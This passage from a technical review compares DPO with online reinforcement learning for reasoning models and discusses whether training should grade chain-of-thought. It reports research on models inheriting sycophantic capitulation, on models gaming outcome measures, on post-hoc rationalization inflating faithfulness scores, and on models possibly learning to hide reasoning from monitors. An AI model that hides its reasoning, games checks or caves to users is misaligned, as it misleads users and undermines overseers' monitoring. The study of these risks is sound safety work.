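If the larger model boxes 90% of its answers and the smaller one 20%, looking for a box identifies the chosen response 85% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this figure. With many models, a habit sometimes appears in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so it is a less reliable clue.

Real preference pairs contain clues besides correctness, such as length and formatting. In data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset with many generators and a language-model judge. For GSM8K problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, with no information about the mathematics. For one pair of models, it separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

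They then trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the judged dataset, and again on the same prompts with responses from the two Qwen3 models. The table shows the average change over the six models, in percentage points.

| Test | Many generators and a judge | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | +8.8 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
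| HumanEval (programming) | +1.6 | −1.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| All seven tests | +2.2 | −0.4 |

The single pair did much worse overall, but most of the gap comes from the instruction-following and programming tests. On each of the two mathematics tests, three of the six models did better with the single pair and the other three with the judged data. The result for a seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, counts more clearly against delta learning. Its GSM8K score rose by 6.3 points with the judged data, but by an average of only 0.5 points with data from five different pairs of models.

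This comparison changes both the number of generators and the way of choosing the preferred response. To separate the two, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to choose the preferred response. Three of four trained models did better on average than with single pairs, mostly because they followed instructions better, but the gains were smaller than with the judged data. So the variety of generators seems to matter, but it accounts for only part of the difference.

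The study measured the superficial clues and the poor results separately, but did not remove the clues to see whether the results improved. It also used small models with extended thinking turned off, so the findings may not carry over to long reasoning traces like those in Olmo 3.

Blank and colleagues found a more worrying example of an inherited habit in Olmo 3's Instruct model, the version that answers without a long reasoning trace. After the model answered a question correctly, they had the user object and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and RLVR left it about the same. Training only on pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels on these pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

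The preference data had almost no examples that could have directly taught a model to give in when a user objects. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 conversations, and the model didn't give up a right answer in any of them. But Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 models that Blank and colleagues trained on different generator pairs, the log of the ratio between the two generators' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. The formula for the best policy predicts this pattern, so developers can't rule out such habits by reading the training pairs. An answer checker that grades only a model's first response would also miss them.

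### Competing explanations for the gains

Chance could explain much of the difference between the four combinations of right and wrong answers, but not the Tülu 3 result. That improvement, about 6 points over 11 tests, is far too large to be chance, and similar data produced a 5-point gain in a second model.

Style and length are harder to rule out. A model can score higher on mathematics by putting its answer where the checker looks for it, or by writing out steps that it used to skip. Writing out the steps is a real improvement in how the model works, even though it starts as a difference in length. But length doesn't predict the overall results well in Curci and colleagues' experiments. Pairs from Olmo 2 models, whose chosen response was usually no longer than the rejected one, gave three models larger average gains than the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs did, and gave two models smaller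 gains.

DPO may also make a model more reliable at using methods it has already learned. This is the most natural explanation when the chosen responses come from a weaker model than the one being trained. A model that solves 66% of GSM8K problems probably can't teach many new methods to one that solves 76%, but training the stronger model to prefer those responses over even worse ones could still discourage careless mistakes. Olmo 3 was also trained on reasoning traces long before its preference stage. In a test during its development, adding such traces and instruction data to an earlier training stage raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

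To test for sharpening, researchers could compare pass@N (the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts) before and after DPO. If pass@N stays the same while single-attempt accuracy rises, the model has become more reliable without becoming able to solve new problems. The benchmark scores in these studies are accuracies for a single attempt or averages over several, which can't distinguish sharpening from a new ability to solve problems.

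*Decomposing the Delta* found that training on pairs built only from mathematics problems also improved performance in programming and science. Better reasoning could explain this, because habits such as tracking conditions and checking each step are useful in all three subjects, whereas the layout of a mathematical answer is not. But learning to use existing skills more reliably could also improve performance across subjects. These studies judged the trained models by their answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

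## Fixed preference pairs compared with online reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 developers got their best results by following DPO with RLVR. Both methods can learn from an answer checker. But developers usually collect DPO's pairs before training, while RLVR keeps sampling new solutions from the model as it changes.

The original case for DPO is weaker when a program can check the answers. In 2023, DPO let developers train without a learned reward model, a value model or repeated text generation. With an answer checker, RLVR doesn't need a learned reward model either, and GRPO also removes the value model, so DPO's only remaining advantage of the three is avoiding repeated generation. The model still has to write solutions to build DPO's preference pairs, but only once, and developers can reuse them. A developer trying ten values of β can use the same solutions for all ten DPO runs, whereas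 each RLVR run has to generate its own.

### What a fixed set of pairs lacks

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, makes mistake A 75% of the time and makes mistake B 5% of the time. Eight samples have a 66% chance of containing no example of B. In that case, the preferred response in every pair is a right solution and the rejected one makes mistake A. Suppose training on these pairs eliminates A but leaves the ratio between right solutions and B unchanged. The model now succeeds 80% of the time but makes mistake B 20% of the time, up from 5%. The old pairs can't correct this because none of them contains B. Eight new samples from the trained model would include B 83% of the time.

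Fixed pairs also miss solutions that the model rarely finds when the pairs are collected. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, eight samples have a 92% chance of containing no right answer, so the problem usually contributes no pairs. Training on other problems might raise the success rate to 10%. Online reinforcement learning could then draw eight new samples, which would have a 57% chance of including a right answer, but a fixed dataset would not be updated with them.

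Online training has the same difficulty at first. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight samples. A hard question yields no right answers and adds nothing to the update, while an easy question gets more samples than it needs. But RLVR has the advantage that it can return to the hard question after the model has improved.

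Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

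The DPO loss is lowest whenever $b$, the probability of the second response, is zero. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't reach this policy, because the reference model never produces the third response and the KL penalty for producing it is therefore infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse.

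*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy if the sampling distribution and the reference model both give every response some probability. The three-response example violates both conditions. A real language model gives almost any text some probability, so the example exaggerates how much of the policy is left undetermined. But real pairs still leave much of it undetermined, because a few samples per problem contain almost none of the possible solutions.

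The theorem describes which policies minimize the loss, but not which ones training finds. To see what training finds, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty limited the effect on PPO. Using an answer checker would remove this weakness of PPO, because the checker can grade a new response correctly as soon as the model writes it.

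### One formula for several training methods

Shao and colleagues compare training methods by writing their gradients in a common form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} w(x, y, j)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) \right]$$

The data source $\mathcal{D}$ determines which responses the model learns from, and the weight $w$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In the table, $m$ is the margin of a preference pair and $p$ is the share of correct responses in a GRPO group. Online DPO, which Shao and colleagues don't list, combines DPO's weights with responses from the current model.

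| Method | Source of the responses | Weight of each token in a right response | Weight of each token in a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Collected demonstrations | $1$ | Not used |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The starting model | $1$ | $0$ |
| DPO | The starting model | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| Online DPO | The current model | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
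| GRPO with outcome labels | The current model | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ |

(The GRPO weights leave out the KL penalty. Shao and colleagues also average DPO's log-ratios over the tokens of each response, whereas the original loss adds them up.)

DPO gives a pair less weight as training separates its two solutions, even if the model still fails at the problem. Suppose the margins of all the pairs for a problem have reached 2.9, which lowers their σ terms from 0.5 to 0.05, but the model makes a new kind of error and still fails half the time. DPO now learns very little from that problem. GRPO's weights depend on how often the current model succeeds, so it gives new correct solutions a weight of 1 and new wrong ones a weight of −1.

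Shao and colleagues tested the effect of the data source with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples solutions from the starting model, with an online version that differed only in sampling from the current model. The two performed about equally early in training, but the online version was clearly better later. This would be expected if fresh samples cause the advantage, since the current model writes much the same solutions as the starting model at first and different ones later. Neither method learns from wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much DPO would gain from sampling from the current model.

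GRPO did even better, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its penalizing wrong responses and varying the size of each update. But GRPO also used a learned reward model instead of the right-or-wrong rule, so these features may not explain the whole difference.

### Why GRPO does not supply process labels

Every method in the table gives all the tokens in a response the same weight, whether or not they belong to a sound step. Replacing DPO with GRPO therefore changes which solutions the model learns from, but the labels still depend only on the final answer.

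The KL penalty makes the weights differ between tokens. It adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to each token's weight, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, so a token that is half as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets an extra 0.04. This adjustment depends on how far the token's probability has moved, not on whether its step is correct.

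*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues the opposite, and its argument has merit when several solutions share the same opening. Suppose two of four solutions to the pencil problem begin with "3 × 12 = 36", and one of them reaches the right answer. The other two begin with "3 × 12 = 38" and fail. GRPO's weights are 1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If every token in the group counts equally, the weights on "36" add up to +1.15 and those on "38" to −1.15. GRPO then favors the good step over the bad one, much as DPO can when many pairs pass through the same step. But as with DPO, this credit measures progress toward the right answer, not whether the step is sound, and it depends on solutions sharing text.

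Shao and colleagues found that GRPO worked better with a reward after each step than with a single reward at the end. However, they followed the Math-Shepherd method, so their step rewards also came from final answers.

### How GRPO with two samples resembles DPO

GRPO's update is closely related to DPO's. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, show this by separating each group into right and wrong responses. If $m$ of $K$ responses are right and $n$ are wrong, and one ignores the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates, the GRPO gradient is

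$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right or the wrong responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derive similar results. With one right response and three wrong ones, the expression is 0.43 times the difference between the right response's gradient and the average of the wrong ones. DPO on the three possible pairs would start by pushing in the same direction, because every pair starts with the same weight.

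With two samples per problem, GRPO learns from a problem when one response is right and the other is wrong, giving them advantages of +1 and −1. Wu and colleagues describe this as an online version of DPO. In their experiments, two-sample GRPO kept 98.1% of the performance of 16-sample GRPO while using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time.

They attribute the result to the similarity between the two responses. The same model writes both responses to the same prompt, so their gradients share a lot of random variation, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. If the correlation between the gradients is ρ, the best possible subtraction leaves $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance, which is 36% for a correlation of 0.8. In DPO on fixed pairs, the same similarity can make correct solutions less likely. Online training is partly protected because a drop in correct solutions shows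 up in the next samples, but Oh and colleagues note recent reports of related instabilities in RLVR.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of two, four and eight, and the training objective fluctuated most with groups of two. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because a noisier objective doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model.

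Group size also changes how much a hard problem counts. Wu and colleagues calculate the average advantage of a response over many groups. For a right response to a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it is $1 - p$ with two samples and $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with a very large group:

| Model's success rate | Average advantage of a right response, two samples | Average advantage of a right response, very large group |
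|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.95 |

With a large group of samples, a correct solution to a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about ten times as much weight in the update as a correct solution to a problem it solves half the time. With two samples, it gets about twice as much. Using two samples therefore changes the update as well as reducing computation.

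GRPO also isn't equivalent to DPO on fixed pairs, despite the resemblance. Two methods can both train a model to favor the right solution over the wrong one in each pair and still produce different models if they weight the pairs differently or train on different ones. Wu and colleagues identify online sampling as the main difference. In their experiment, a pairwise method did nearly as well as GRPO with larger groups when the current model wrote both solutions, which suggests that learning from one right and one wrong solution at a time isn't DPO's main weakness.

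### Direct comparisons

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on tasks ranging from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better in every experiment. They attribute earlier, weaker PPO results partly to poor tuning. They found that PPO worked best with normalized advantages, large batches and a reference model updated slowly toward the policy. On real preference data, DPO did worse when the dataset's responses differed from what the model itself would write, and improved when they reduced this mismatch.

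Their best-known result comes from CodeContest, a set of programming competition problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten of them. The previous system, AlphaCode, had 41 billion parameters and solved 16.4%. This shows that PPO can work well on hard programming problems, but the comparison doesn't measure PPO's advantage over DPO, because AlphaCode was a different model.

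Swamy and colleagues argue that checking can be easier to learn than writing, but their argument concerns learned rewards. An answer checker removes the need to learn how to check final answers. This should help online training more than DPO on fixed pairs, because RLVR can use the checker on every new solution, while DPO uses it only on the solutions collected at the start.

Online sampling may help little when the reward is poor. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) compared methods on open-ended chat, where no program can check the answers. All the methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each model's score was how often a judge preferred its responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. DPO scored 40.3%. GRPO scored 39.9% with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 41.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper's own method kept GRPO's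 online sampling but replaced the single reward with separate scores for several aspects of quality, and it reached 56.5%. In this experiment, the choice of reward mattered much more than the choice between DPO and ordinary GRPO. The result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where automatic checks of the final answer are nearly always right.

Oh and colleagues compared offline and online training for reasoning by measuring accuracy against training time, using two H200 GPUs for each method. Their offline method, Future Policy Approximation, reached 73% on MATH-500 in about 3 hours, including an hour to generate the solutions. DAPO, an online method that improves on GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

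That timing test did not include DPO. In the main experiment, where all the offline methods used the same sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO raised the MATH-500 score from 56.8% to 69.4%, and Future Policy Approximation raised it to 74.5%. A better loss therefore gained about 5 points over DPO without new samples, so fixed data can't fully explain why DPO falls short of online methods.

This is good evidence that offline training can take less computing time, but it doesn't show that offline training can match RLVR's best results. The timing test used one small model and compared the time each method took to reach roughly the same score. With more time and harder problems, the online method could keep finding new solutions after the offline one had exhausted its data. The comparison also comes from the developers of the offline method, although they repeated their main experiments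 with three random seeds.

Fixed pairs also worked well for programming. DPO raised the same model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 32.0% to 40.3%, and Future Policy Approximation reached 41.6%.

The source of the fixed solutions may also matter. When Oh and colleagues trained the model with DPO on the public Step-DPO pairs, it averaged 44.2% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.9% when they used pairs from its own solutions. Their other two offline methods also did worse on the public pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model didn't write those solutions itself. The two datasets also differ in size, problems and the use of single steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

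### Refreshing the pairs

Developers can give DPO new samples without switching to another method. In iterative DPO, they sample solutions, build pairs, train the model and repeat, usually for a few rounds. In online DPO, the current model generates new pairs throughout training. In the example with mistakes A and B, a second round would probably produce pairs that reject B.

Refreshing the pairs also reduces the harm from labels that never vary. Once the model always solves a problem, there are no wrong solutions left to reject, so training on that problem stops.

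The evidence that sampling new pairs during training closes the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning is encouraging but incomplete. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a second round of sampling helped more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round did. The two-sample version of GRPO is stronger evidence, since it uses online pairs and nearly matches GRPO with 16 samples. But it uses GRPO's weights and limits on updates instead of the DPO loss, so it doesn't show that online DPO would do equally well. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO did better than iterative DPO in every case.

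Later rounds bring smaller gains in some experiments. Shao and colleagues ran two rounds of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, updating the reward and reference models in between, and most of the improvement came in the first round. Generating new solutions for each refresh also takes time. If developers refresh the pairs at every step, DPO needs a sampling loop too and loses its remaining computational advantage over RLVR.

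It is less clear whether online training helps models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Shao and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from their 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the majority answer right more often but didn't increase the share of problems with at least one right answer, so the model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Shao and colleagues suggest this may be because they reused questions from the fine-tuning stage and used a simple sampling method. The later RLVR study, which counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, did find gains, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Fresh samples can still help by correcting new mistakes, even when they don't lead the model to new solutions.

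### What developers do now

Some recent models skip preference training. In May 2026 JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, released Mellum 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion parameters that uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages after pre-training: supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR on mathematics and on programming tasks whose solutions can be run. JetBrains released one version that answers directly and another that writes a reasoning trace first, and trained both with RLVR.

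Other developers, including those of Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and LLM-jp-4, still include a preference-training stage. Oh and colleagues note that LG AI Research, a South Korean laboratory, has used SimPER, a related offline preference method, in large-scale post-training.

Umer and colleagues describe a field that uses RLVR for mathematics and code and preference training for open-ended tasks. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE only partly fit this division, because their developers also applied DPO to reasoning traces, though not with outcome labels. The choices described in such technical reports may reflect cost or habit rather than performance. Scores after each training stage, like those for Olmo 3, are better evidence of how well a method works.

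## Whether training should grade the written reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether training should grade a model's written reasoning, and test scores can't settle the question. Some want people to supervise the reasoning itself, because a model trained only on results may come to rely on methods that no one has examined. Others want to leave the written reasoning ungraded. They worry that grading it will teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers, and that the written reasoning will then be less useful as evidence of how the model works.

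### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Written reasoning is sound if its steps are correct and together justify the answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. It can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model has seen the pencil problem before and recalls that the answer is 31. It then writes "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31" because solutions usually look like that. This reasoning is sound but unfaithful, since the model would have answered 31 without it. Now suppose a model looks for the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 20 by trying only whole-number sides, and writes down exactly that search. Its reasoning is faithful but unsound, since the search doesn't rule out a larger rectangle with fractional sides.

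An answer checker accepts both solutions. A careful judge of the steps rejects the rectangle solution but accepts the pencil solution, because nothing in the text shows that the model didn't need the calculation. Finding that out takes an experiment. Researchers could change 36 to 46 in the trace and let the model continue. A model that relies on its trace should now answer 41, while one that recalled the answer will probably still give 31. (The test isn't conclusive, because a model that gives 31 may also have noticed the planted error and corrected it.)

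### The argument for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argue that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. A process-based system breaks a task into steps that people understand, and each step is supervised. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, it might search for studies, check whether each one is a randomized trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person can check these steps without knowing whether the supplements help.

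Grading the written reasoning works even when nobody can observe the outcome in time to check the answer, as with the effects of a policy over several decades. It also has a safety advantage. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and it may not distinguish good results from results that only seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually raise its score by corrupting the measurement, if that is easier than doing the task.

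The safety argument is weaker for mathematics problems with known answers than for code. In mathematics, a model can't easily get a wrong final answer marked correct, but in code it can write a program that passes the tests without doing what its users need.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also admit that training on outcomes is hard to resist. Developers could almost always improve a system's score on any single measure by training the whole system on it, but the parts would gradually lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and moved to training everything together.

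They propose more than grading a reasoning trace. They want separate components with separate jobs, whereas a language model is one large network that writes down steps. A judge who approves every step has checked the text, but not the computation that produced it. As they note, neural networks are always trained on outcomes to some extent, since each layer learns whatever makes the whole network work. Step labels therefore provide only part of the assurance they want from process supervision.

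### The argument for leaving the trace ungraded

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It treats the trace (also called the chain of thought, or CoT) as a rare chance to see how a model reasons. An automated monitor can read the trace and flag signs of harmful intent before the model acts.

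They expect the trace to be informative because of how current models are built. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. The results of later layers can reach earlier layers only through the text the model has written, so a long enough calculation has to use the trace as working memory. People can usually read the trace because pre-training taught the model to use words much as people do.

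On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write down its reasoning, though it may still tend to. Korbak and colleagues call the need necessity and the tendency propensity, and they consider propensity the less reliable basis for monitoring.

When rewards depend only on the final answer, training favours traces that help reach it, however they look. Grading the trace can also reward how it looks. Suppose a model always recalls the answer to the pencil problem, but writes "I remember this one, it's 31" half the time and the full calculation the other half. An answer checker gives both responses a reward of 1, so the best policy leaves them equally common. If a judge of the reasoning instead gives the calculation 1 and the admission 0.5, then with β at 0.1 the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the calculation over the admission by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148. The admission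 falls from half of the responses to less than 1%, so the traces rarely show that the model still recalls the answer.

The same judge could help in the rectangle example. If the model finds its answer by working through the trace, then teaching it to write the sides as 5 + d and 5 − d changes how it solves the problem. Whether grading improves the reasoning or only its appearance therefore depends largely on whether the model needs the trace. Grading seems safer on hard problems, where the model is more likely to need the trace, than on easy ones, although even on hard problems a trace can leave out part of the reasoning.

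Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could make models reason in safer ways and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and they don't propose banning it. They accept that developers might reasonably choose it if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the trace only slightly less informative.

They also don't claim that outcome training keeps the trace faithful. They cite several studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that traces are incomplete records of how models reach their answers. Heavy outcome training may also make the trace less readable, since people no longer write or judge most of the text that shapes the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a mild example. The 2026 RLVR study described earlier also found that accuracy can improve even when another model can rarely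 recover the answer from the trace.

Training can also affect the trace indirectly, even when the trace isn't graded. A penalty on length may lead the model to skip important steps, and rewarding final answers for looking good may change the trace because the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues also warn that future models may learn to hide their reasoning from monitors.

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, some researchers instead measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from what a model writes and does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate each trace on legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains). These ratings are easy to collect, but the pencil solution written after the fact would score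 well on both. High ratings are therefore better evidence that a trace is a readable, complete argument than that the model used it.

### What developers do

OpenAI has argued for leaving the reasoning trace ungraded since at least 2024. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes its explanation that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the trace. OpenAI's guidelines for safer training, published on September 29, 2026, advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't settle what developers should do when they build preference pairs. In *Managing frontier AI risk*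 (November 2026), OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

Anthropic (2025) has described a similar practice. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports its evaluations of the model, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

Both companies have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training.

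Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained a trace, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 0.02% of the time. For an error affecting 0.01% of inputs, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time. Developers could catch more errors by changing only the trace in many sampled episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

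OpenAI found that graders had seen reasoning traces during the training of some of its recent models, including traces from 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it checked for damage, it found that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score.

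In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The rest of its concern is about rare effects. If the grader penalized a kind of statement found in 0.1% of the traces it graded, the penalty would affect only 15 in every million training attempts, too few to show up in an average score. But training on this scale involves so many attempts that the model might still learn to omit such statements.

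OpenAI ran other experiments in which it graded traces and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents did. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that other properties may change at different speeds. The accidents are therefore reassuring about small amounts of grading, but much less informative about what would happen if a developer deliberately graded every trace.

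Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that two other influences matter more than the accidental grading did. Training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and developers sometimes fine-tune new models on text from earlier ones, which may pass on the earlier models' habits of leaving things out. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, though mainly through routes other than the accidental grading.

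### How the dispute applies to DPO

The developers' rules and accidents all concern reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Like RLVR, DPO changes the probability of the whole trace even when the label is based only on the final answer. But with such labels, neither method grades the trace in the sense that worries Korbak and colleagues, because an answer checker doesn't reward reasoning for looking good.

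Training can still discourage a way of writing that tends to accompany wrong answers. Suppose a model sometimes admits in its trace that it is guessing, and that it answers correctly in 25% of those responses and 80% of the others. By the formula used earlier for sound and unsound methods, 12 preference pairs favour a trace without the admission for every one that favours a trace with it. DPO can fit these pairs by teaching the model to guess less, which is useful, or to guess without admitting it, which makes the trace less faithful. With RLVR, the new wrong solutions would include unadmitted guesses, so omitting the admission would help less over time. This correction doesn't happen with a fixed set of pairs, because it includes no new solutions.

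DPO grades the written reasoning when a judge reads the trace to choose the pairs, as when GPT-4 finds the first wrong step for a step-level pair or a model ranks two right answers by their reasoning. In these cases, the objection to grading traces in reinforcement learning also applies to DPO. In delta learning, nobody reads the traces, but any difference in how openly the two models describe their reasoning might still carry over to the trained model, as the habit of giving in to users did in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

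A few experiments use DPO to make reasoning more faithful. At the end of 2025, *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically compared the two methods for this purpose. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO to do better on one measure of faithfulness and then tested them on others. Four of the measures change the trace and look at what happens to the answer:

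| Measure | Change to the trace | What a faithful model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it short | Often change its answer |
| Adding a mistake | Insert an error | Often change its answer |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with meaningless text | Often change its answer |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it | Keep its answer |

To see what explained the higher scores, the researchers read the traces that had improved most. They selected the 20 largest increases on each measure across four DPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and 100 science questions. These 80 cases came from only 27 different questions. Fifteen of the questions appeared in the lists for two or more measures and 12 in just one, so the measures overlap but don't measure quite the same thing.

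*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents the same analysis and identifies three recurring changes. In some cases the reasoning agreed better with the answer, and in others it became more condensed. The third change was post-hoc rationalization, in which the model justifies an answer it has already chosen. This is close to the opposite of faithfulness, yet it appeared among the largest score improvements. That supports the worry that training a model on a measure of its reasoning can raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. However, the analysis covered only the largest increases, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

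Formatting problems can also affect the scores. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) used DPO to train models to be faithful to intermediate structures, the organized results that the final answer should depend on. Results were generally stable over three runs, but Llama-3.1 8B varied more on two of the tests, mainly because it had trouble following the required output format and the program sometimes couldn't read its responses.

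These experiments show that DPO can change how a model's answers relate to its written reasoning. But they used preference pairs that targeted faithfulness, so they don't show what happens when the labels come from final answers. Researchers could test this by training one model on pairs chosen by an answer checker and another on pairs chosen by a judge of the reasoning, then planting the same errors in both models' written reasoning and comparing how often each model's answers change.
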